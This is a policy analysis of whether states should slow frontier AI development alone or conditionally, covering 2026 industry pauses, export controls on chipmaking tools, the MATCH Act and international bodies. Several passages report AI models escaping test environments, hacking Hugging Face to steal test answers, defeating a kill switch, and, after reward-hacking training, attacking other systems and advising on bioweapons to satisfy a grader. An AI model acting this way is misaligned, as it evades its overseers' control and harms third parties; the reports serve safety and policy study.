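A state that slows its own AI developers gives up part of its lead, whereas one that bans chip sales mainly gives up money. Self-restraint therefore looks like the clearest case of a unilateral control that sets back the state imposing it without stopping its rivals. Neither Washington nor Beijing has ordered a slowdown, so the closest evidence comes from American AI companies, whose leaders argued in 2026 that development might have to slow down.

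### The July 2026 letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A week later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and about a hundred more soon signed. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count showing that early signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

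The signatories warned that once AI systems do most AI research, progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

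OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording. Both companies later went further. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and favoured limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both companies were now asking for a slowdown that would also apply to their competitors.

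### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work in 2026. Most of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the earlier pauses, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the last one.

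| Company and date | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks, for about a month | It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty and reinstated them once fixed |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Training resumed with more monitoring, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
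| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | The tests and most of the training resumed |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed without live internet access |

The pauses burdened the companies. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. Its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed for the monitored activity. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in a security drive that began in April, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

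But the companies stopped to repair specific failures and resumed when they were satisfied with the repairs. Neither accepted a limit on how capable its next model could be, and no outside body could order or confirm the pauses. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means choosing safety when it conflicts with speed, from pacing across the field, which requires government and industry to coordinate. It counts its own measures as pacing within a company.

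The companies did not coordinate either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later. Each company was reacting mainly to its own incidents, so the episode is weak evidence about whether one developer would follow another's example.

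A short pause may not fix the problem that prompted it. On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI described its hardened research systems, an internal model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

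### The case against slowing down alone

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the remark but disagrees with its conclusion. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) raises a similar objection to Amodei's proposal.

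Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and stops development. Its companies lose sales, investors and perhaps staff, and its armed forces wait longer for better systems. Chinese developers, who have made no promise to stop, catch up in about seven months and then build the system that the Americans thought too dangerous. The danger arrives slightly later, but from companies whose precautions the US government can neither set nor inspect. If the government backs down and lets its own developers restart, they have no lead left, and so less room for caution than before they stopped.

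Some people in China reason the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. Liu wrote that if he delayed his company's training, other companies' models would develop anyway and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He speaks for himself and not for Beijing, but American researchers who signed the July letter describe the same pressure.

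Hardly anyone in the public debate proposes the policy Bessent rejected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a pause keeps proposing a treaty with China while an opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. The essay quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs. The objection to a unilateral pause still matters for smaller measures, because a state that requires a three-month delay at home also gives its rival an advantage, though a smaller one than a year-long pause would.

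The objection assumes that China can advance just as fast without new American models to learn from, that the United States gains nothing from the extra time, and that China's own developers face no restraint. It also assumes that a lead is worth keeping almost regardless of the consequences. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead consists of, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination.

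### Does China's progress depend on America's?

The fast-follower argument is that Chinese developers advance partly by learning from American models, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can copy published ideas, see which products work, or train on American models' outputs (distillation). mtslive suggests in *America First* that if this dependence is strong enough, the United States could slow the whole field without a treaty.

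A simple formula shows how much dependence the argument needs. Let L be the lead in months, T the length of the pause in months, and d the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. Before the pause, both sides advance at the same speed and the lead stays constant. During the pause the leader stands still, and the follower keeps only the 1 − d of its progress that it makes independently. Each month therefore closes the gap by 1 − d months, and the lead left at the end is L − (1 − d)T. With an illustrative lead of seven months, the results are:

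| Share of progress that depends on the leader (d) | Lead left after a six-month pause | Longest pause before the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 2.5 months | 9.3 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 5.5 months | 28 months |

A slowdown reduces the lead in the same way as a stop. Developing at half speed for twelve months uses up as much of the lead as stopping for six, because the progress the follower gains from the leader's work also falls by half.

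The formula favors the argument by assuming that borrowing ends on the first day of the pause. A follower seven months behind still has seven months of existing American work to absorb. Gan's model allows for this. If d stayed at 0.81, its starting value in Gan's model, the formula would give a follower six months behind almost 32 months to catch up. In Gan's model the follower needs only 12, the same time the formula gives for a constant d of 0.5.

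A rival may also respond by working harder. If d is 0.5 and the follower speeds up its own research by half, a six-month pause leaves the leader 2.5 months ahead instead of 4. The argument also holds only if every leading American developer stops. If OpenAI paused while Anthropic and Google continued, Chinese developers would still have new American models to learn from. The companies might break competition law by agreeing to stop together, a problem that one OpenAI signatory of the July letter raised. A pause of this kind therefore probably needs government support.

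Nobody has published a reliable value for d. After the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about it. According to the software developer Willison, Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". If the accusations are true, d is above zero, but we would still not know from them how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation. Both the administration and Anthropic also have reasons to emphasise distillation.

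There is also evidence of independent work. As mtslive acknowledges, Chinese developers invented several techniques that American laboratories now use. For example, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, published in 2024, reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. A developer capable of such work would not stall for long if American releases stopped. The essay calls its own case speculation and proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from public American ones.

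Until somebody does, a government should plan for a low d. With a seven-month lead, it could pause for a few months and stay ahead whatever the value of d, provided the lead is real and the rival does not speed up much. A one-year pause would preserve some of that lead only if d were above about 0.4, and the evidence is not strong enough to assume that.

### Using the time for safety

A pause that uses up the whole lead may still be worthwhile if the leader learns how to build the next system more safely. Gan found a large gain from this kind of pause by one country alone, but only by assuming that the first country to finish also ended the danger from the other country's programme.

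Anthropic's April freeze is a small example of how developers can use extra time. The company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. To find out how much this mattered, its researchers later trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, and it was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Spending a month repairing faulty tasks therefore probably made later models safer, although some faulty tasks stayed in training because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

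Engineers knew how to do that work and needed time to do it. More time may help less with problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as predicting whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so once it is much more capable. Some of that research may also require stronger models, which a pause in training would delay.

A government can use each month of its lead only once. If d is zero, a three-month pause now reduces a seven-month lead to four months, and a second such pause reduces it to one. Months used to pause work on today's models will not be available later, when the danger may be greater.

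Research findings can remain useful after the lead is gone. The Center for American Progress recommends that the United States and China both publish their research on keeping AI under human control, and sees a case for some American publication even if China publishes nothing. Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models that people use worldwide, which would lower the shared risk without an agreement.

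### What China already requires

Some supporters of American regulation point out that China already regulates AI before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

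A technical standard issued in February 2024 listed 31 risks to test for, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and invasions of privacy. Providers had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable.

These rules leave out most of what worried the signatories of the July letter. They exempt research and development that does not reach the Chinese public, so a company may train a model of any capability and use it internally. They also do not apply to services offered only abroad. The 2024 tests mainly covered forbidden or harmful content and had no category for a model's ability to hack computers, help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

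The rules are weak evidence that China would match an American slowdown, because the government introduced them largely to control what people read, not in response to another country's restraint. They do show that Beijing is willing to make its companies wait for approval and has officials who can enforce this. They also undermine the claim that any pre-release test puts American companies at a disadvantage against unregulated rivals, since Chinese developers have filed hundreds of models and are still only months behind. That small gap also means the rules cannot have slowed the race much.

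Some signs suggest that Beijing might go further. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control". The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders may fear an accident at an American laboratory more than one at home, because they believe they have their own companies under control. If so, Beijing would have a selfish reason to want American developers to slow down, but not necessarily to slow its own.

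Ahead of the planned talks, China's state broadcaster posted conditions relevant to a government considering self-restraint. The United States would first have to prove that any rules bind its own companies equally, and it should investigate those companies and have outsiders audit them. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States is already close to meeting these conditions. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

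The US administration has built what the Center for American Progress calls a secret licensing system for new American models, which exempts Chinese open-weight models. The United States therefore restrains American developers more than their Chinese competitors in its own market. It cannot use that restraint to persuade Beijing while it keeps the rules secret.

### Slowdowns, release delays and ordinary safety rules

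People on both sides of the argument often use "slowing down" for measures with very different effects on a country's lead.

A *slowdown* limits how fast developers make their models more capable, including models they never release. The formula applies directly, so the rival gains (1 − d)T months. The claim that acting alone gives the worst of both worlds is strongest for a slowdown.

A *release delay* makes a developer wait before offering a finished model to the public, but lets its laboratory keep working. If Chinese developers learn from public American models, the delay slows them without slowing American research, and the lead inside the laboratories grows to L + dT. With a six-month delay and a d of 0.5, a seven-month lead would grow to ten months. The developer loses revenue, but the country need not fall behind, and defenders get time to repair their systems before attackers have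 the new model. But a release delay does not prevent accidents during development. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, and one of the two models involved was never meant for release.

*Ordinary safety rules* require developers to test models, contain them securely, monitor them and report incidents. They set developers back much less than a slowdown would. Suppose a law made all American developers adopt monitoring with the same 20 percent compute overhead as OpenAI's, and applied it to all their compute, though OpenAI monitors far less of its own. The American advantage in compute over China would fall from about seven times to just under six. Even if China ignored the rules, they would lower a risk that all countries share, because an escaped American model can attack computers anywhere. The second condition for the worst of both worlds would therefore not hold.

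Refusing even these rules for fear of falling behind also has drawbacks. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Its supporters think each month gained in AI development helps national security more than oversight could by removing risks. If every government thinks this way, they all drop their safeguards, none gains a lasting advantage, and all become more exposed to accidents and attacks.

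Abiri says the policy makes sense only if leads last, rules slow innovation substantially, and going faster makes a country safer on balance. He disputes the first condition by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A short-lived lead also weakens the case for pausing alone, because the leader has less time to pause before others catch up. Much of his evidence on innovation comes from environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. That evidence supports well-designed testing requirements better than it supports a halt in training, because carmakers had to make cleaner engines but did not have to stop developing them.

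His remaining argument is the most relevant to national security. Without rules, he expects cheaper disinformation and cyberattacks soon, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems nobody can control. A country that removes its safeguards to stay ahead of China would face all of these threats from its own companies' models. This is a good reason to keep ordinary safety rules whatever China does, but it does not answer Bessent's objection to pausing alone.

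### Restraint that depends on others

Instead of stopping alone or racing, a government that fears being left behind can adopt *conditional restraint*, a commitment that takes effect only if others match it. For example, Congress could pass a limit on the largest training runs that takes effect ninety days after the president certifies that China has adopted an equivalent limit, and that ends if China drops its own.

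In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival can get a payoff of 4 by racing against a state that restrains itself unconditionally. If the state restrains itself only when the rival does, the rival gets 3 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. Restraint is then the rival's best choice, provided each side can detect cheating quickly.

Conditional promises can also leave both sides waiting. If the United States promises to slow down once China does, and China promises to slow down once the United States does, both can keep their promises without slowing down. They need a common starting date, or an event that triggers both commitments at once.

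Several proposals describe how a joint pause could work. David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then other countries. The supporter in the same essay suggests a "red line" that would start a joint pause and "green lines" for the safety measures that would end it. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others all pause. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

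*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that each company start by delaying its next major release by two weeks, then lengthen the delay by two weeks with each further release, up to a limit of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Everyone can see release dates, and if a rival breaks the agreement, a company can release its own finished model at once, so it risks little by going first. But as with any release delay, companies could keep improving their models in private, and the longer they held back releases, the further the unreleased models could get ahead of the public ones.

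Voluntary arrangements would also face the competition-law problem. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and called on the companies to work together. A state legislature cannot protect those companies from federal antitrust law, but Congress could. A federal law would also give Beijing a firmer commitment to match than a promise by rival executives.

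Beijing would also have to believe that a conditional offer was meant to restrain both countries. In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow down and Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the plan. From an American point of view, the two requests fit together, because the United States can pause for longer if a shortage of chips slows China's efforts to catch up. To Beijing, they look like a plan to slow down only once China can no longer catch up. Chip controls may therefore make it less risky for the United States to pause alone, but harder to negotiate a joint pause.

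## Deciding which states have to take part

An export ban works only if other suppliers join it, while a joint pause requires the rival to take part. A government that can't reach its aim alone must therefore decide whose agreement it needs before deciding what to ask for. The possible members are the allied countries that supply the technology, the rival, and all other countries. Each new member closes a gap in coverage, but it also brings its own interests and may gain the power to block decisions.

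### Why allied suppliers matter

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* identifies the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as controlling chokepoints that the United States does not. ASML's chipmaking machines are Dutch, but their mirrors and most powerful lasers come from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, respectively. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon in Japan make other chipmaking tools. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the chips, and South Korea supplies most of the high-bandwidth memory. Soon after the United States introduced its controls in October 2022, a US official told Reuters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

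The Netherlands and Japan joined after months of talks, and in March 2023 both announced that they would restrict chipmaking tools. Japan's licence requirement, for 23 types of equipment, took effect in July and the Dutch one in September, eleven months after the American rules. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile machines that can make chips for many years. CSIS cites customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

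The new controls were also weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens would still be free to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, which Americans could no longer do. Neither country would blacklist particular Chinese companies or restrict supplies to Chinese firms that make chipmaking tools. The United States also presumes it will refuse a licence for China, but Japan made no such presumption.

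Part of the explanation is legal. Most allies built their export laws around international agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They can add an item to a national list, as the Netherlands did under an EU rule that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security. But they have no equivalent of the American *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. EU countries cannot blacklist a company under export law and have to use sanctions instead. Japan's blacklist covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Taiwan went further in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its blacklist.

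Companies can easily avoid an export control that does not cover their foreign subsidiaries. In 2019 Japan began to require licences for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licence requirement did not apply. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could get around its government's China controls in the same way.

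The Netherlands and Japan acted in 2023 under laws they already had, Japan's dating from 1949, so weak legal powers do not explain the delay. They could have acted sooner if they had wanted to, or if the United States had persuaded them earlier.

### How supplier groups hold together and break

The United States has organised its allies to withhold technology from rivals before. From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) kept weapons, nuclear materials and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc and China. It grew to seventeen members, including Japan and nearly all of NATO. CoCom had no treaty, and its members met in Paris to agree on common lists of controlled goods. Any member could block another's request to sell a listed item.

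CoCom lasted because its members feared the same enemy and depended on American protection. From 1951, the United States also threatened, by law, to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Cooperation was weaker where members disagreed about the danger. In the 1950s the United States insisted on a longer list of restricted goods for China than for the Soviet Union, and in 1957 Britain, which wanted the trade, stopped applying the longer list. Other members soon did the same.

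Companies cheated too. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Soviet shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines for making submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. The allies learned of the sale only because an employee of a trading company reported it, years after delivery. Japan then stiffened its penalties.

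The worst dispute came in 1982. Western European governments had agreed to buy Soviet gas, and their companies were supplying turbines and compressors for a pipeline from Siberia. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the pipeline, although CoCom had never agreed to control this equipment. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies using American designs under licence.

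Even Reagan's closest allies refused to obey the American ban. France ordered the local subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to comply. Washington cut off American exports to the companies that broke the ban, but it backed down in November in return for a promise to study East–West trade policy together. The gas reached Western Europe in 1984.

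Washington therefore had power over foreign companies but could not use it for long against several allied governments at once. CoCom survived, and its members tightened controls on computers and other goods they all considered dangerous. They disagreed about the pipeline because the Europeans saw it as a source of energy and Washington saw it as a source of Soviet income.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later with Russia as a member, and its founding document says that it is not directed against any state. Members agree on control lists, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and none can veto another's sale. These rules suit a group that wants to keep arms out of unstable regions, but not one trying to hold back China, because Russia can block any addition to the lists. Some members now coordinate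 controls outside the formal process, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

### Five ways to win over an ally

**Persuasion** works best when an ally shares the security concern and loses little by acting. Governments that host chip toolmakers often have a lot to lose. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts China's share of the Dutch toolmaker ASML's revenue at about a fifth. Beijing also applies pressure. In 2022 its ambassador in The Hague warned that "China won't just swallow this" if the Netherlands followed the United States.

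The United States can impose **extraterritorial rules** without a vote in an ally's parliament. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip, counting chips made with American machines as American. CSIS concludes that that definition covers practically every chip in the world. The rule also applies to South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory. South Korea could earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, so an ally can either administer the controls itself or have Washington do it.

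**Ranking countries** gives them a reason to improve their position. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. For everyone else, the rule capped most large purchases at about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and a government could roughly double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. This was the closest the United States has come to selling chips in return for safeguards. But the middle tier included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India, and the European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed.

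**Supply-chain coalitions** offer investment and status. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, factories and energy behind AI. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026. Bean considers it the best-placed group of its kind but found few tangible results, and he reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused.

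On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups, including one on technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration leaves out the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, three of the five chokepoint suppliers. The State Department said in March it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much it had spent. A proposed system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama with up to $50 million, could help customs officers catch smuggled chips if it is built.

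Countries that join have not gained much trust either. Four days after Singapore signed the declaration, the new BIS rule on data centres took effect, making Singapore one of the five countries whose chip purchases need extra licences.

**A legal deadline** combines persuasion with a threat, and Congress is close to adopting one.

### The MATCH Act

The bill's full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. Its Senate sponsors include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican Pete Ricketts. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts complains that the United States restricts chipmaking tools more tightly than its allies do, which "puts American companies last".

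The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on 2 April, would start a clock on the day it became law:

- **At once:** American officials start asking supplier countries to ban sales of chokepoint tools to the whole of China, and to ban both sales and servicing for particular advanced factories.
- **Within 60 days:** They give Congress a list of the tools and factories, which they then review every year.
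- **Within 90 days:** They tell Congress which allies have not acted and what incentives might persuade them. The bill provides no money for incentives.
- **Within 150 days:** They either certify that every supplier country has adopted the controls or name those that haven't. For the countries they name, the United States imposes the controls itself, either by claiming authority over the tools or by restricting the American components inside them.

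Officials could extend the last deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The United States could lift its controls for an ally that adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its controls. The act would expire after five years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. On 8 December, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego still suggested that it might have to wait until 2027, but the defence bill released that day included it. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original. It would still forbid the use of American technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy. Neither chamber had passed the final defence bill.

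*The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that a deadline in law makes the threat to allies credible. A president can keep postponing a confrontation with the Dutch government, and allies who expect this have little reason to hurry. Allied delay let China stockpile in 2023, which gives the argument some support. But the bill would also give Chinese buyers five months' warning, or eight with the extension. In 2023 the gap between announcement and enforcement was about four months in Japan and six in the Netherlands. Officials would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling only if they asked for the extension.

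The Dutch government treats the bill as a matter of sovereignty. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in publicising the quarrel, but Dutch officials have made the same objection to Western media, calling the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU's trade commissioner also insisted that allies agree on export controls through consultation. When Europeans complained to the White House, it told them that the bill was Congress's initiative (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The same Taiwanese report cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed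 controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

The dispute resembles the one over the pipeline, since Washington would again be using American technology to overrule allied governments on trade they consider their own business. Washington has more leverage this time because ASML builds the light sources for its machines in San Diego, whereas European companies could finish the pipeline without further American help. The two sides also already agree that China should not have the most advanced tools, and are arguing about older ones. The Dutch government might therefore give in where France and Britain did not. But ASML would then have a reason to replace American parts over the following decade, as European satellite makers once did.

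The MATCH Act would give allies something they have lacked, American controls on chipmaking tools that the next president could not drop in a trade deal. The Dutch government could more easily justify a lasting sacrifice than one that Washington might make pointless within months. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* goes too far in predicting that the act would make the controls almost immutable, since there is a five-year expiry date.

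### Why a coalition of allies leaves the race running

If all five suppliers adopted the American controls in full, China would have no legal source of the restricted tools and memory until its own companies learned to make them. But the controls would not require any coalition member to train models more slowly or test them more carefully. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthened its catch-up time by only six weeks, and the delay made the world safer only if the leader paused during it.

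Pax Silica's founders do not intend a pause. In Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who leads the initiative, describes secure supply chains as one of three fronts in a contest and repeats President Trump's promise that "we will win the AI race". Beijing sees the coalition the same way. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. A supplier group can therefore succeed as a denial control and still make Chinese leaders less confident that Americans would ever accept joint restraint.

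David Krueger's sequence for a conditional pause instead starts with the two rivals, the United States and China, before any other country. Their companies build nearly all the leading models, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger without waiting for anyone else.

A small group is also easier to trust. In the assurance game, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to hold back too. Suppose that each rival is 90 percent likely to keep an agreement, that they decide independently, and that a single cheater ruins it. With one rival, the agreement has a 90 percent chance of holding. With six, the chance is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, and with seven it is 48 percent, so a cautious state would race even though each partner would probably comply. The calculation applies only to states that could build the dangerous system themselves. Adding other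 countries lengthens the talks but does not lower the odds.

Other countries can undermine a pact between two states. A developer facing limits at home could move its training to a data centre in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies already rent American chips. Allies might also resent a bargain that Washington made without consulting them, especially if it traded away a control that had cost their companies sales. In that case, the Netherlands would have given up part of ASML's Chinese business for nothing.

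The first two circles can also work against each other. China would probably value access to chipmaking machines more than it valued the H200, so these machines may be the best concession Washington has to offer. The MATCH Act would make that concession very hard to offer for five years. To keep both options open, a government could include a clause in such a law that allows the controls to end as part of a verified agreement with the rival. The House version of the act allows relief only for allies. So far, no law like the MATCH Act has been in force during the US–China talks of 2026.

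### Bringing in everyone else

Governments already have several places to discuss AI with most of the world, and none of them limits what a developer may build.

| Body | What it had done by late 2026 | Whether it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly appointed 40 experts in February 2026 to summarise the evidence on AI every year | No. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it |
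| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The UN scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 | No. Its chairs summarise the discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it in July 2025, with a headquarters in Shanghai, and has since launched it | China's proposal set no limits on developing or exporting AI |
| AI summits | Declarations at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and safety promises from 16 companies at Seoul | No. Both the declarations and the promises are voluntary |
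| Network of national AI institutes | Joint tests of models and shared testing methods since 2024 | No. Members keep their own rules, and China does not belong |

AI agreements have gained wide membership by giving up substance. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a broader text. Both later signed the New Delhi declaration, which attracted more than 80 signatories by focusing on access to AI and its benefits. One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, but it exempts national security and China has not signed it.

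The UN bodies have similar gaps. The resolution that created them limits both to non-military AI, which excludes much of what the United States and China fear from each other. The United States was also one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel. The Chinese organisation cannot restrain American companies unless the United States joins.

These bodies can still do things that a small group cannot. Joint restraint is the better choice only for governments that believe the danger is real, and a scientific panel with Chinese and American members could give both governments an account of the evidence that neither can dismiss as the other's propaganda. The institutes can help more practically, by testing models. In July 2026, British and American tests measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without needing Beijing's permission, because anyone can run an open-weight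 model. If the network's members agreed on how to run such tests, a later treaty could refer to their methods instead of setting out new ones.

### Chip access in return for safeguards

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has proposed a way to connect the three circles. His *Secure Chips Agreement*, described by Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would turn export controls from a punishment for rivals into a condition that any country could meet. It has three parts:

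1. Each country regulates its own frontier developers. They notify the government before a very large training run, protect their models from theft, report on how they use their data centres and share safety tests.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, certifies that the country's rules are good enough. Belfield would grow it out of the network of AI institutes and the summits.
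3. Countries that sell advanced chips supply only those with a certificate.

Belfield would start enforcement with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add records of who holds it and random audits. Security features on the chips would come later.

The proposal relies on the small number of companies involved. Belfield notes that each item the main nuclear supplier group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The agreement would also need to watch only the five to ten companies able to pay for the largest training runs. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms let developers reach the frontier with far less compute.

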